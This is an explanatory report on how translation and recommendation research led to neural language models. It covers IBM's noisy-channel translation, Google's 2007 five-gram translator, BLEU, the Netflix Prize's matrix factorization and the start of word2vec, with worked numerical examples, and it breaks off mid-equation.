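# How translation and recommendation research led to the transformer and to general-purpose language models

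## Translation and recommendation as prediction problems

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, computer systems that take in text and give a probability to each word that could come next. Almost all of today's language models use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate sentences. Around the same time, Google, Netflix, Facebook and other firms were building recommender systems, which predict what a person will click, watch or buy and use those predictions to rank the choices. This report explains how engineers came to use methods built for translating sentences and ranking videos in chatbots.

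One reason is that the three tasks are mathematically similar. Each involves predicting the next item from the ones before it, so a technique that works for one has a fair chance of working for another.

### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce language models with the phrase "so long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. A chatbot produces its answers the same way. If the text so far is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" is added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

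Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words. German ones often don't: Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word title by Einstein. (The examples below use whole words, to keep the arithmetic short.)

The idea is much older than chatbots, and its name came from speech recognition. According to Manning's Stanford lecture *History of Natural Language Processing*, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM defined and named the "language model" in 1975. IBM's models used counts of short word sequences, and engineers used such models to choose between words that sound alike, to correct spelling and later to translate. Manning adds that hardly anyone saw them as a route to artificial intelligence, which researchers expected to require models of memory, stores of knowledge, planning and abstract reasoning.

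### Translation as prediction

A translator has one more thing to go on than a plain language model, namely the sentence in the original language. Call that source sentence $x$ and the translation $y$, made up of the words $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_N$. The probability of the whole translation is then a product of next-word probabilities, which *A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (2019) writes as

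$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$$

Here $y_{<n}$ stands for the words already written, and the vertical bar means "given". Manning's lecture translates "I am a student" as "Je suis étudiant". With invented numbers, a system might give "Je" a probability of 0.9 as the first word, "suis" 0.8 after "Je", "étudiant" 0.7 after "Je suis", and ending the sentence there 0.95. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.48. The clumsier "Je suis un étudiant" might get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.12, so the system would choose the first.

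No program can compare every possible sentence this way, because a vocabulary of 80,000 words allows about 512 trillion three-word strings. In practice, a program builds the sentence from left to right and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings at each step.

The people who built these systems saw that they were closely related to language models. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) described the half of their Google translator that writes the French as essentially a language model, "except that it is conditioned on the input sequence". Without the English sentence as input, that half would be a model that continues French text.

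### Recommendation as prediction

For a recommender, the "text so far" is a person's history. YouTube's engineers posed their problem as a question about which videos a user is most likely to watch next, given that user's activity, according to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog's summary of the system that Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described. In symbols, the system estimates

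$$P(w_t = i \mid U, C)$$

which is the probability that the video $w_t$ watched at time $t$ is video $i$, given the user $U$ and the context $C$. If someone has just watched the first two episodes of a series, the third should get a high probability, much as "Darwin" does after "Charles".

This is next-item prediction. YouTube also tried removing a video from the middle of someone's history and training the system to guess it from the videos on both sides, but the system did better when it predicted the next watch from past watches alone. According to The Morning Paper, the engineers' explanation is that people watch episodes in order and tend to discover a genre through its best-known artists before moving on to smaller niches.

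Translation and recommendation differ in ways that affect the engineering. A translation model generates a sentence one word at a time, feeding each word back in to predict the next. YouTube's 2016 system made one round of predictions and kept the top few hundred videos, which a second network then ranked more carefully. A translation model also selects from tens of thousands of words, while YouTube had millions of videos. A source sentence limits the acceptable translations far more than a viewing history limits what somebody will want to watch.

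### Where the probabilities come from

In both kinds of system, the probabilities come from a neural network, which is made of many small units that each do a simple calculation. A unit multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results, usually makes a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes on a single number. Engineers stack the units in layers, so that one layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The weights are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 2014 translator had 384 million parameters, and YouTube's 2016 models had about one billion. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion.

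A neural network can only work on numbers, so each word or video is represented by an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers, or vector. Sutskever and colleagues used 1,000 numbers per word. In the experiments that del Río (2016) describes in *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, a set of university slides, YouTube used 256 per video. Training sets these numbers along with all the other parameters, so nobody decides in advance what each one should mean. Items that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. The user gets an embedding too. YouTube's network averaged the vectors of the videos a person had recently watched, combined the result with searches, location and other details, and passed it all through several layers to produce one vector for that person at that moment.

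Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 256, the user's vector is (2, 1), and there are only three videos. The network scores each video by multiplying the matching numbers in the user's vector and the video's vector, then adding the products.

| Video | Embedding | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Sharpening knives | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
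| Football highlights | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The last two columns show a softmax, the standard way to turn scores into probabilities. Google's *Deep neural network models*, a page from the company's course on recommenders, gives the rule. Raise $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, even when its score is negative, and the division makes the values add up to one. Raising an item's score by one point multiplies its odds relative to the other items by about 2.7. The 2014 translator also ended with a softmax, over 80,000 French words instead of three videos.

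Training starts with parameters that are little better than random and corrects them using real examples. Say the user in the table watched the video about knives. A common measure of the error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. Here it is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. If the network had given the right answer a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The training program then calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves it a small step in that direction. This method is called gradient descent, and Google's *Softmax training* describes variants of it as the usual way to train such a recommender.

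In the three-video example, the program moves the knife video's vector towards the user's vector by an amount proportional to the shortfall in its probability (1 − 0.24). It moves the other vectors away from the user's vector in proportion to the probability that each wrongly received. With a step size of 0.1, the knife vector goes from (0, 1) to about (0.15, 1.08) and the bread vector from (1, 0) to about (0.87, −0.07), while the football vector barely moves. Running the softmax again gives the knife video a probability of 0.39, with a loss of about 0.95. A real system also adjusts the layers that produced the user's vector, and it repeats the process over many more examples, which numbered hundreds of billions at YouTube.

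Translation training works the same way. Sutskever and colleagues trained their network to increase the average logarithm of the probability of the correct translation. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this goal splits into a separate next-word prediction problem for every word of every translated sentence. Jurafsky and Martin describe the training of chatbots' language models in nearly the same terms. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the program supplies the correct word and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely next time.

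### Why large firms took up these two tasks

Training of this kind needs an enormous supply of questions with known answers. For most language tasks of the 2000s, people had to write the answers by hand. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that this was why machine learning on language had succeeded most in speech recognition and translation, even though both are much harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic. They pointed out that organizations such as the European Union and news agencies translate every day because they need to, and their work leaves behind matching texts in two languages. Nobody routinely labels parts of speech, so researchers who want such labels must pay skilled people, who work slowly and often disagree. All three authors worked at Google, which stood to benefit from methods that favor whoever has the most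 data, but their argument has held up well. The 2014 translator learned from 12 million sentence pairs in a public collection, with 304 million English words and 348 million French ones.

Training examples are even easier to collect for recommenders, because users produce them by using the product. YouTube counted each video a user finished as a correct answer. The company that runs the service owns these records, whereas a university could download the translation data.

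Labels taken from user behavior were not always reliable. A watched video is weak evidence that the viewer was glad to have watched it, and a click is weaker still. The Morning Paper quotes the engineers' complaint that ranking by clicks promotes "deceptive videos that the user does not complete". The engineers had the ranking network predict watch time instead, which is a better but still imperfect measure of satisfaction.

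Both tasks also let engineers measure small improvements. In translation the usual measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's output matches human reference translations. A computer can calculate BLEU scores overnight, without a panel of bilingual judges. Sutskever and colleagues reported that five of their networks working together scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a system of the older phrase-based kind. The best result published by then was 37.0.

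Recommenders can be tested more directly with an A/B test, in which a firm shows two versions of its system to two groups of users and compares what they do. YouTube still uses these tests, and *PLUM* (2025), which describes a recommender that YouTube built from a language model, reports results against the previous system. Small improvements are worth pursuing because recommendations account for "a large majority" of watch time on YouTube, according to a speaker from the company in a talk published by AI Engineer.

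### Three ways one project can help another

People often make the stronger claim that translation and recommendation together produced the transformer. To test it, we need to look at how each one helped.

The most direct kind is a method, meaning some part of an earlier project's design, such as a type of layer or a training goal, that reappears in a later one. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a history of AI after the 1980s, notes that work on neural translation inspired attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. Methods can also move in the opposite direction, from language modelling to recommendation. YouTube's engineers modelled the network that picked candidate videos on an existing language model for learning word vectors.

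A project can also pay for hardware and software that others later use. Manufacturers developed graphics processors (GPUs) to draw images, and by the first decade of the 2000s researchers were using them to train large neural networks. The 2014 translator took about ten days to train on a machine with eight GPUs. Buyers of graphics cards therefore helped make neural translation affordable, although none of its design came from computer graphics. The link can be closer within a single company. YouTube built its recommender on the software that Google later released as TensorFlow, a general toolkit for neural networks, and a product of that size gives a firm good reason to keep improving its tools.

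Finally, a project can supply another with people or data. IBM's speech researchers in the 1970s needed a great deal of English text, but little was machine-readable. Communications of the ACM reports that their best source was a 100-million-word collection of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. The antitrust actions supplied data for speech recognition but no ideas. People are harder to classify because they bring what they know. A student of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton took a new approach to speech recognition to Google, where it soon reached Android phones, so the company gained both an employee and a method. If an engineer moves from recommendations to language and leaves the old techniques behind, the recommendation work has contributed only staff.

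Published designs and their inventors' citations show which methods were borrowed, and budgets and hardware purchases show who paid. A shared formula is weak evidence of borrowing by itself. The softmax appears in YouTube's recommender, in the 2014 translator and in every chatbot, but lecture slides from Stanford (2026) present it as a typical tool of statistics and machine learning, so each field could have taken it from that common source independently.

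## Google's 2007 translator and its web-scale language model

By 2007, Google had a translator that relied on counts of five-word sequences taken from about two trillion words of text. It used no neural network. IBM's speech researchers had developed the basic design, and an annual contest that the US military started gave Google a reason to improve on it.

### IBM's formula

Most translation programs of the 1980s worked from dictionaries and grammar rules that specialists wrote by hand. IBM's group wanted to estimate probabilities from existing translations instead. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues traced the idea to Warren Weaver, who suggested it in 1949. Other researchers soon dropped it on theoretical grounds, but the IBM team thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text.

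Let $f$ be a French sentence and $e$ a possible English translation. The program should choose the $e$ with the highest probability given $f$. Bayes' rule, a standard identity in probability theory, lets us rewrite that probability:

$$P(e \mid f) = \frac{P(e)\,P(f \mid e)}{P(f)}$$

The French sentence is fixed, so $P(f)$ is the same for every candidate and the program can ignore it. The program searches for the English sentence that maximizes $P(e) \times P(f \mid e)$. Engineers call this the noisy-channel approach because it treats the French as an English sentence distorted by a bad telephone line.

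The first factor, $P(e)$, is a language model, which measures how plausible the English is. The second is the translation model, which measures how well the English accounts for the French. If the French is "le chat noir", a crude translation model might rate "the cat black" and "the black cat" equally, since both contain the right words. The language model would give "the black cat" a far higher probability, so the system would choose that version. A big practical advantage of this division is that a language model needs only English text, which is vastly more plentiful than translated text.

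IBM tested its language model by splitting English sentences of ten words or fewer into separate words and having the program put them back in order. It restored 24 of 38 sentences exactly and arranged another eight in a different order that kept the meaning.

The translation model needed pairs of matching English and French sentences. Canadian law requires the proceedings of parliament to appear in both languages, and IBM extracted about three million pairs from these records. Nobody had marked which French word went with which English one. The program started by treating all matches as equally likely and used those guesses to weigh the possible alignments of each pair. It then re-estimated the probabilities from the weighted alignments and repeated the process. It learned that "the" becomes "le" with probability 0.61 and "la" with probability 0.18, and that "hear" becomes "bravo" with probability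 0.99, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

The translations were poor. On 73 new sentences, with English limited to 1,000 common words, Brown and colleagues judged 48% of the results reasonable and 37% ungrammatical. One weakness they identified was that the program could not combine several English words to produce one French word, so it had to get "aller" from "go" alone and treat the "to" in "to go" as producing nothing.

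Phrase-based translation, the standard method of the 2000s, dealt with this by using short runs of words as its units. A phrase-based program splits the source sentence into these runs, looks up likely translations of each in a table learned from sentence pairs, and tries different combinations and orders. The Arabic and Chinese systems in *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) considered up to 30 translations for each phrase. The language model chooses among the many resulting combinations, so the quality of the translation depends heavily on it.

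### The contests and BLEU

In 2001 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began a series of translation evaluations as part of a program called TIDES. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, took over coordinating them in 2006, according to LDC's *NIST 2005 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Evaluation*, a catalog entry for the test data. The 2005 round covered Arabic to English and Chinese to English. Under the rules in NIST (2005), any researcher could enter for free, but entrants had to attend a workshop afterwards and discuss their findings in detail.

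Google's entry that year was a system that learned from documents paired with their translations, as Google research scientist Och explained in *The machines do the translating* (2005). It won all four of the tests it entered by a wide margin, according to Global By Design's *Google Wins Machine Translation Showdown*. It beat competitors including IBM, several universities and Systran, an established translation company.

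The usual score in these contests was BLEU. Papineni (2002) modelled it partly on the word error rate, which had guided work on speech recognition for over a decade.

To compute BLEU, a program finds what share of the words in the machine's translation also occur in a human reference translation, then does the same for two-, three- and four-word sequences. Suppose the reference is "the minister spoke to the foreign press" and the machine wrote "the minister spoke to the press".

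| Sequence length | Sequences in the machine's version | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 words | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 words | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The program multiplies the four shares to get 0.4, then takes the fourth root to get 0.795. It then applies a penalty for brevity, since otherwise a machine could score well by writing only the few words most likely to be right. For a six-word output and a seven-word reference, the penalty is $e^{1-7/6}$, or 0.846. The final score is 100 × 0.795 × 0.846, or about 67.

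BLEU scores for single sentences can be badly wrong. IBM's 1990 system translated "C'est pourtant très simple" as "It is still very simple", where the official record had "Yet it is very simple". The translation is good, but it scores zero because the two versions share no four-word sequence. Researchers therefore pool the counts of matching word sequences over a whole test set, where such accidents matter less. They also used BLEU to tune a translator's settings, such as how much weight to give the language model, by choosing the values that scored highest on sample sentences.

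### Counting five-word sequences

Google described its language model in Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. "Large" referred to a table of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words, and a five-gram model predicts each word from the four before it. If "I really like this" occurs 6,800 times in the training text and "I really like this restaurant" occurs 17 times, the model gives "restaurant" a score of 17 ÷ 6,800, or 0.0025. (These counts are invented.)

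The trouble comes with sequences that never occur. Suppose the text doesn't contain "I really like this bakery". A score of zero would rule the sentence out, although there is nothing wrong with it. Google's solution was a rule called "stupid backoff": drop the earliest word, look up the shorter sequence, and multiply the result by a fixed penalty. Writing $f$ for a count and $w_{i-k+1}^{i}$ for the $k$ words ending in $w_i$, the rule is

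$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-k+1}^{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f(w_{i-k+1}^{i})}{f(w_{i-k+1}^{i-1})} & \text{if } f(w_{i-k+1}^{i}) > 0 \\[2ex] \alpha \, S(w_i \mid w_{i-k+2}^{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A typical value of $\alpha$ is 0.4. If the program gets down to a single word, it divides that word's count by the total number of words in the training text.

For the bakery sentence, suppose the four-word sequence "really like this bakery" is also missing, but "like this bakery" occurs 30 times and "like this" occurs 600,000 times. The program has backed off twice, so the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 30 ÷ 600,000, or 0.000008. That is above zero but about 300 times lower than the score for "restaurant".

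The rule is "stupid" because the scores for all possible next words need not add up to one, so they aren't true probabilities. More careful methods take some probability away from sequences in the training text and divide it among the missing ones, which takes extra calculation. Stupid backoff needs only counts and division. In a patent application with the same title as the paper, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explained how to spread the work over many computers. Each machine counts sequences in its own share of the text, and a second set of machines adds up the counts. The system stores sequences that begin with the same two words together, so the machine that holds the count for "I really like this restaurant" also holds the one for "I really like this".

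More text improved the translations, but with diminishing returns. According to Monz, the 2007 paper found that each doubling of news text in the language model added about 0.5 BLEU points, while each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. At the rate for web text, going from one billion words to two trillion, about 11 doublings, would add around 1.6 points. Three doublings of news text would add nearly as much. News probably helped more because the contests mostly tested translation of news, but the web offered far more text.

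### From 12 hours to a tenth of a second

The version that won the contest was far too slow for a public service. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, told the story to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 (*Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*). Contestants received 500 sentences on a Monday and had to return the translations by Friday. Dean saw that Google had won and asked Franz Och, the team's leader, when the system would launch. Och said it couldn't, because it took 12 hours to translate a sentence.

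The program kept its counts on disk and made about 100,000 disk reads for every word it translated. A disk of that period took roughly ten milliseconds to move to a new position, so the reads would have taken nearly 17 minutes per word, or 12 hours for a sentence of about 43 words. That alone could account for the delay. At 12 hours each, 500 sentences would take one machine 250 days, so the team must have run many machines at once to meet the deadline.

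Dean spent two or three months on the problem with Och's team. They compressed the counts to fit them all in the memory of 200 machines, where a lookup takes a tiny fraction of the time. They also changed the translator to send its 100,000 or so requests for a word as one batch, which the machines processed in parallel. Translating a sentence then took about 100 milliseconds, more than 400,000 times faster than before.

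This work made a model of that size usable in a product without changing what it predicted. Dean says Google then began using large language models for other things, such as suggesting completions as a person types.

### Spelling and adverts

Google had already used language models on a smaller scale. In about 2001 Noam Shazeer, who later co-invented the transformer, built a spelling corrector for search queries that ran in the memory of a single machine. Dean remembers testing it with "scrumbled uggs Bundict" and getting "scrambled eggs benedict". IBM's formula suits this task because a misspelled query is a distorted version of the one the user meant. A corrector must consider both how likely each intended query is and how likely someone is to mistype it that way.

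Advertising led Google to another kind of text model. Its AdSense service places adverts on other people's websites, so it needs an automatic way to work out what each page is about. Google used a system called PHIL, short for Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner, for this. Datta's *PHIL*, the abstract of a talk by a Google employee, describes it as a system that "learns concepts by learning an explanatory model of text". ArnoldIT's *Google Search* (2018) dates its public disclosure to 2003. Steven Levy's book *In the Plex*, quoted in *Google's Second Most Important Algorithm?* (2018), says the team chose the name because it sounded friendly. A Google engineer named Phil kept getting emails about the system and begged for the system to be renamed.

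A talk abstract on Meetup describes Rephil, apparently a later version of PHIL, as a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities in which each node stood for a concept. The program found the concepts by itself in terabytes of text, then estimated which of them best explained the words on a new page. It identified "apple pie" as sharing topics with "chocolate cake" but having little to do with "apple ipod". PHIL shows that advertising gave Google a commercial reason to model text long before the 2007 translator. Its method was a separate line of work from the transformer, which is not a Bayesian network.

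### Did military money put translation first?

Andrew Ng, who started Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, argues in *The Unlikely Roots of Large Language Models* that many techniques in today's language models began in translation because of US military intelligence funding. The agencies had huge amounts of foreign text and speech to analyze, so for decades they paid for research on translation and speech recognition. Ng says this led researchers to give the two applications "disproportionate attention". His examples of techniques that came from translation include the transformer, BLEU and the usual method of splitting rare words into pieces. Ng also took DARPA money for early deep-learning work at Stanford, and says that this led directly to Google Brain.

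Google's translator partly fits this argument. DARPA's contests covered Arabic and Chinese, and a company thinking only of its customers might well have started with Spanish or German. *Evaluation Campaigns*, a page from an online guide to statistical translation research, says that competitions drive the field and names DARPA's as the most notable. The contest also seems to have brought Dean into the project, since the winning result prompted his question to Och.

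The evidence about money is weaker. Google supplied its own staff, web text and computers. IBM got its training data thanks to Canadian law, and its 1990 paper names no military sponsor. IBM's methods did come from speech recognition, which the agencies also wanted, so some military influence may have reached translation that way. But Ng gives no funding figures, and we can't show that translation got a disproportionate share without knowing what other language tasks received. Halevy and colleagues gave another explanation for translation's prominence, which is that people translate documents anyway and so leave researchers plenty of free examples. The two explanations are compatible. The military helped to choose the languages and the test for Google's work, and Google paid to do that work on a large scale.

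### What n-gram models could not do

A five-gram model predicts each word from only the four words before it. In "the keys that the caretaker left in the kitchen are missing", it must predict "is" or "are" from "left in the kitchen", without "keys". Lengthening the window doesn't help much, because the number of possible sequences grows too fast. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows $10^{25}$ five-word sequences, and two trillion words of text can contain at most one in five trillion of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but many are ordinary sentences that nobody has written.

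The deeper problem is that the model learns nothing about one word from another. Monz gives the example of an Arabic news story whose translation should have included "controversial press statements" but instead read "press statements of controversial and accused him". The language model's training text, 630 million words and punctuation marks, didn't include the correct sequence, and the model had no way to apply the general pattern that English adjectives come before nouns. Similarly, a thousand sentences about liking a restaurant wouldn't raise the score of "I really like this bakery".

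Shazeer shared the general doubt that n-gram models could lead to artificial intelligence, and told Patel that many people at the time were more excited about Bayesian networks. Early neural language models made next-word prediction seem to him "the best problem in the world". The task is simple to state, and the web supplies trillions of examples. Google's translator already had that task and much of that data in 2007, but it stored what it learned as separate counts for each exact sequence of words.

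## The Netflix Prize and learned vectors for films and words

Most of Netflix's customers had never rated most of its catalog, so the company had to predict what someone would think of a film from that person's other ratings and from other people's. Google's translator had much the same problem with missing word sequences. The most effective single method in Netflix's public contest gave every customer and every film a short vector. A few years later, researchers at Google learned vectors for words using mathematics that turned out to be very similar.

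### The contest

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by mail and used a program called Cinematch to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. The company's researchers knew of many rival methods, but the published tests used only a few million ratings each, and the small team would have needed a long time to try every method on a billion ratings. Reed Hastings, the chief executive, suggested a contest, according to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), which three of the contestants co-wrote.

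Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have about 8.5 billion cells, 98.8% of them empty. The data barely fit in a laptop's memory, so almost anyone could take part. Contestants had to predict another 2.8 million recent ratings that Netflix withheld. The company posted scores for half of these on a public leaderboard and judged the prize on the other half, so no one could win by tuning a program to the leaderboard.

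The measure of accuracy was the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For $N$ true ratings $r$ and predictions $\hat{r}$, it is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (r - \hat{r})^2}$$

If a program predicts 4, 3 and 2 stars and the customer gives 5, 3 and 4, the errors are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares average 1.67, and the square root of that is 1.29. Squaring makes one error of two stars count as much as four errors of one star.

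*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that predicting each film's average rating produced a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 1.05. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525 on the half of the data that decided the prize. Netflix offered $1 million for an RMSE 10% lower than Cinematch's, which meant 0.8572 or less, and $50,000 each year for the most progress toward that goal.

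On July 26, 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, submitted predictions with an error of 0.856704. Twenty minutes later The Ensemble, another alliance, submitted predictions with an error of 0.856714. Only four decimal places counted under the rules, so the teams tied at 0.8567 and the prize went to the earlier entry.

When it announced the award, Netflix said that the winners had to publish their methods but kept ownership and could license the work to other companies. Netflix also announced a second contest, with customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes in the data. It canceled the second contest after two researchers showed that someone might be able to identify customers even from the limited data in the first contest.

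### How matrix factorization works

Matrix factorization fills in the empty cells of the ratings table. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, who belonged to the winning team, predict the rating that user $u$ will give to film $i$ as

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i \cdot p_u$$

In the first three terms, $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ is how far the film's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and $b_u$ is the same for the user. None of these terms reflects individual taste. In their example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars above average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars below average, so the three terms add up to 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3, or 3.9 stars.

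The last term accounts for taste. The film has a vector $q_i$ and the user a vector $p_u$, and the program multiplies them as in the earlier YouTube example. If *Titanic* has the vector (0.2, 0.6) and Joe has (1, −1), the product is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the prediction falls to 3.5 stars. These vectors are invented, and those in real systems had 20 or more numbers each.

Training looks for the biases and vectors that make the following total as small as possible:

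$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\right)$$

The first part is the squared error on the known ratings. The second is a penalty on large numbers, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps the vector of a customer with only three ratings close to zero, so predictions for that customer rely mostly on averages. Without it, the program could choose an extreme vector that fits those three ratings perfectly but predicts other ratings badly.

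Suppose Joe actually gives *Titanic* 4 stars. The error $e$ is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and the program corrects both vectors by gradient descent with a step size $\gamma$:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e\,p_u - \lambda q_i), \qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e\,q_i - \lambda p_u)$$

It changes each bias $b$ by $\gamma(e - \lambda b)$. With $\gamma$ = 0.1 and $\lambda$ = 0.02, one step gives:

| | Before | After |
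|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*'s vector | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.25, 0.55) |
| Joe's vector | (1.00, −1.00) | (1.01, −0.97) |
| *Titanic*'s bias | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Joe's bias | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Predicted rating | 3.50 | 3.72 |

The program then moves on to the next rating and goes through the whole set many times. Because one person's rating changes *Titanic*'s vector, it also changes the predictions for people who have never seen the film. With 40 numbers per vector, about 20 million numbers stand in for a table of 8.5 billion cells.

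The approach is closely related to singular value decomposition (SVD), an older technique that specialists in document search already used to split a table into smaller ones. Standard SVD needs a complete table, so earlier recommenders had filled the gaps with guesses, which took a lot of computation and could distort the data. A contestant using the name Simon Funk popularized the simpler approach of looping over only the known ratings, and described it on a blog in December 2006. Funk's error of 0.8914 on the leaderboard data was already more than 6% below Cinematch's.

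These programs had no information about what any film was about. Still, when Koren and colleagues plotted films by the first two numbers in their vectors, one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle. *Annie Hall* was next to *Citizen Kane*, but the third number in their vectors separated them.

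### The neural entry from Toronto

*Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering* (Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton, 2007) describes a neural network that a team at the University of Toronto tried. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has two layers of units, with connections only between the layers. The team's first layer held a customer's ratings, with five units per film, one for each possible score. The second had 100 hidden units, each either on or off, and these units came to stand for patterns in people's taste. To predict a rating, the program used the customer's known ratings to calculate how likely each hidden unit was to be on. It passed those probabilities back to the units for the new film, where a softmax gave the probability of each score. The predicted rating was the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities.

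The team handled the empty cells by giving each customer a separate network that contained only the films that customer had rated. The networks shared their weights, so the networks of two customers who had rated *Titanic* used the same connections for it. During training, the program counted how often each rating and each hidden unit were on together, first with the real ratings and then with ratings that the network had reconstructed. It adjusted each weight according to the difference.

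The best version of the Toronto network outperformed a factorization model with 40 numbers per vector, "but not by much". The comparison favored the network because it used information that the factorization model did not. Netflix had told contestants which films each customer had rated in the withheld data, though not the scores. More usefully, the two methods made different mistakes, and combining several versions of each gave an error more than 6% below Cinematch's.

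### What Netflix put to use

Amatriain, who worked at Netflix, described in *Big & Personal* (2013) how the company used the results. The team that won the first yearly prize in 2007 had spent more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms. Netflix's engineers picked out the two best, factorization and an RBM. Factorization alone had an error of 0.8914 and the RBM 0.8990, the reverse of their order in Toronto's tests, so neither method was clearly superior. A simple blend of the two had an error of 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch. Before putting both into service, Netflix had to adapt them to handle more than five billion ratings and to take account of new ones as they arrived.

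The winning system blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new ones and decided the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people played, searched for and abandoned. Predicting star ratings had become one small part of choosing what to show. Lowering the RMSE further may not have been worth much more effort, because people don't rate consistently. Feuerverger and colleagues thought a 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could achieve with this data.

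Bell and colleagues had drawn much the same lesson from their 2007 entry. Most of the improvement came from relatively few methods, and the rest were useful mainly for winning contests.

### Vectors for words

Researchers were learning vectors for words before the Netflix Prize. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that addressed the weakness of n-grams. It looks up a vector for each of the previous few words, joins them end to end, and passes them through a hidden layer to a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Training gives "restaurant" and "bakery" similar vectors, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

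The drawback of such networks was the amount of calculation needed to train them, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) worked out in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. With ten previous words, 100 numbers per word and 500 hidden units, connecting the word vectors to the hidden layer takes 10 × 100 × 500, or 500,000, multiplications for every word of training text. A softmax over a million words takes 500 million more, although arranging the vocabulary as a tree reduces this second figure to about 10,000.

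The Google team's solution, which became known as word2vec, removed the hidden layer. One version averages the vectors of the words on either side of a gap and predicts the missing word. The other, called skip-gram, uses a single word to predict its neighbors. With the tree shortcut and the same sizes as above, the averaging version needs about 3,000 multiplications per word of text. These models are cruder than Bengio's, but they can learn from far more text in the same time.

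In a second paper, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the tree with a simpler method called negative sampling. Skip-gram keeps two vectors for each word, $v$ for when it is the starting word and $v'$ for when it is a neighbor. For each real pair in the text, such as "Paris" with "France" nearby, the program also makes up $k$ false pairs by combining "Paris" with random words. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

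$$\log \sigma(v'_{\text{France}} \cdot v_{\text{Paris}}) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{\text{random}_j} \cdot v_{\text{Paris}})$$

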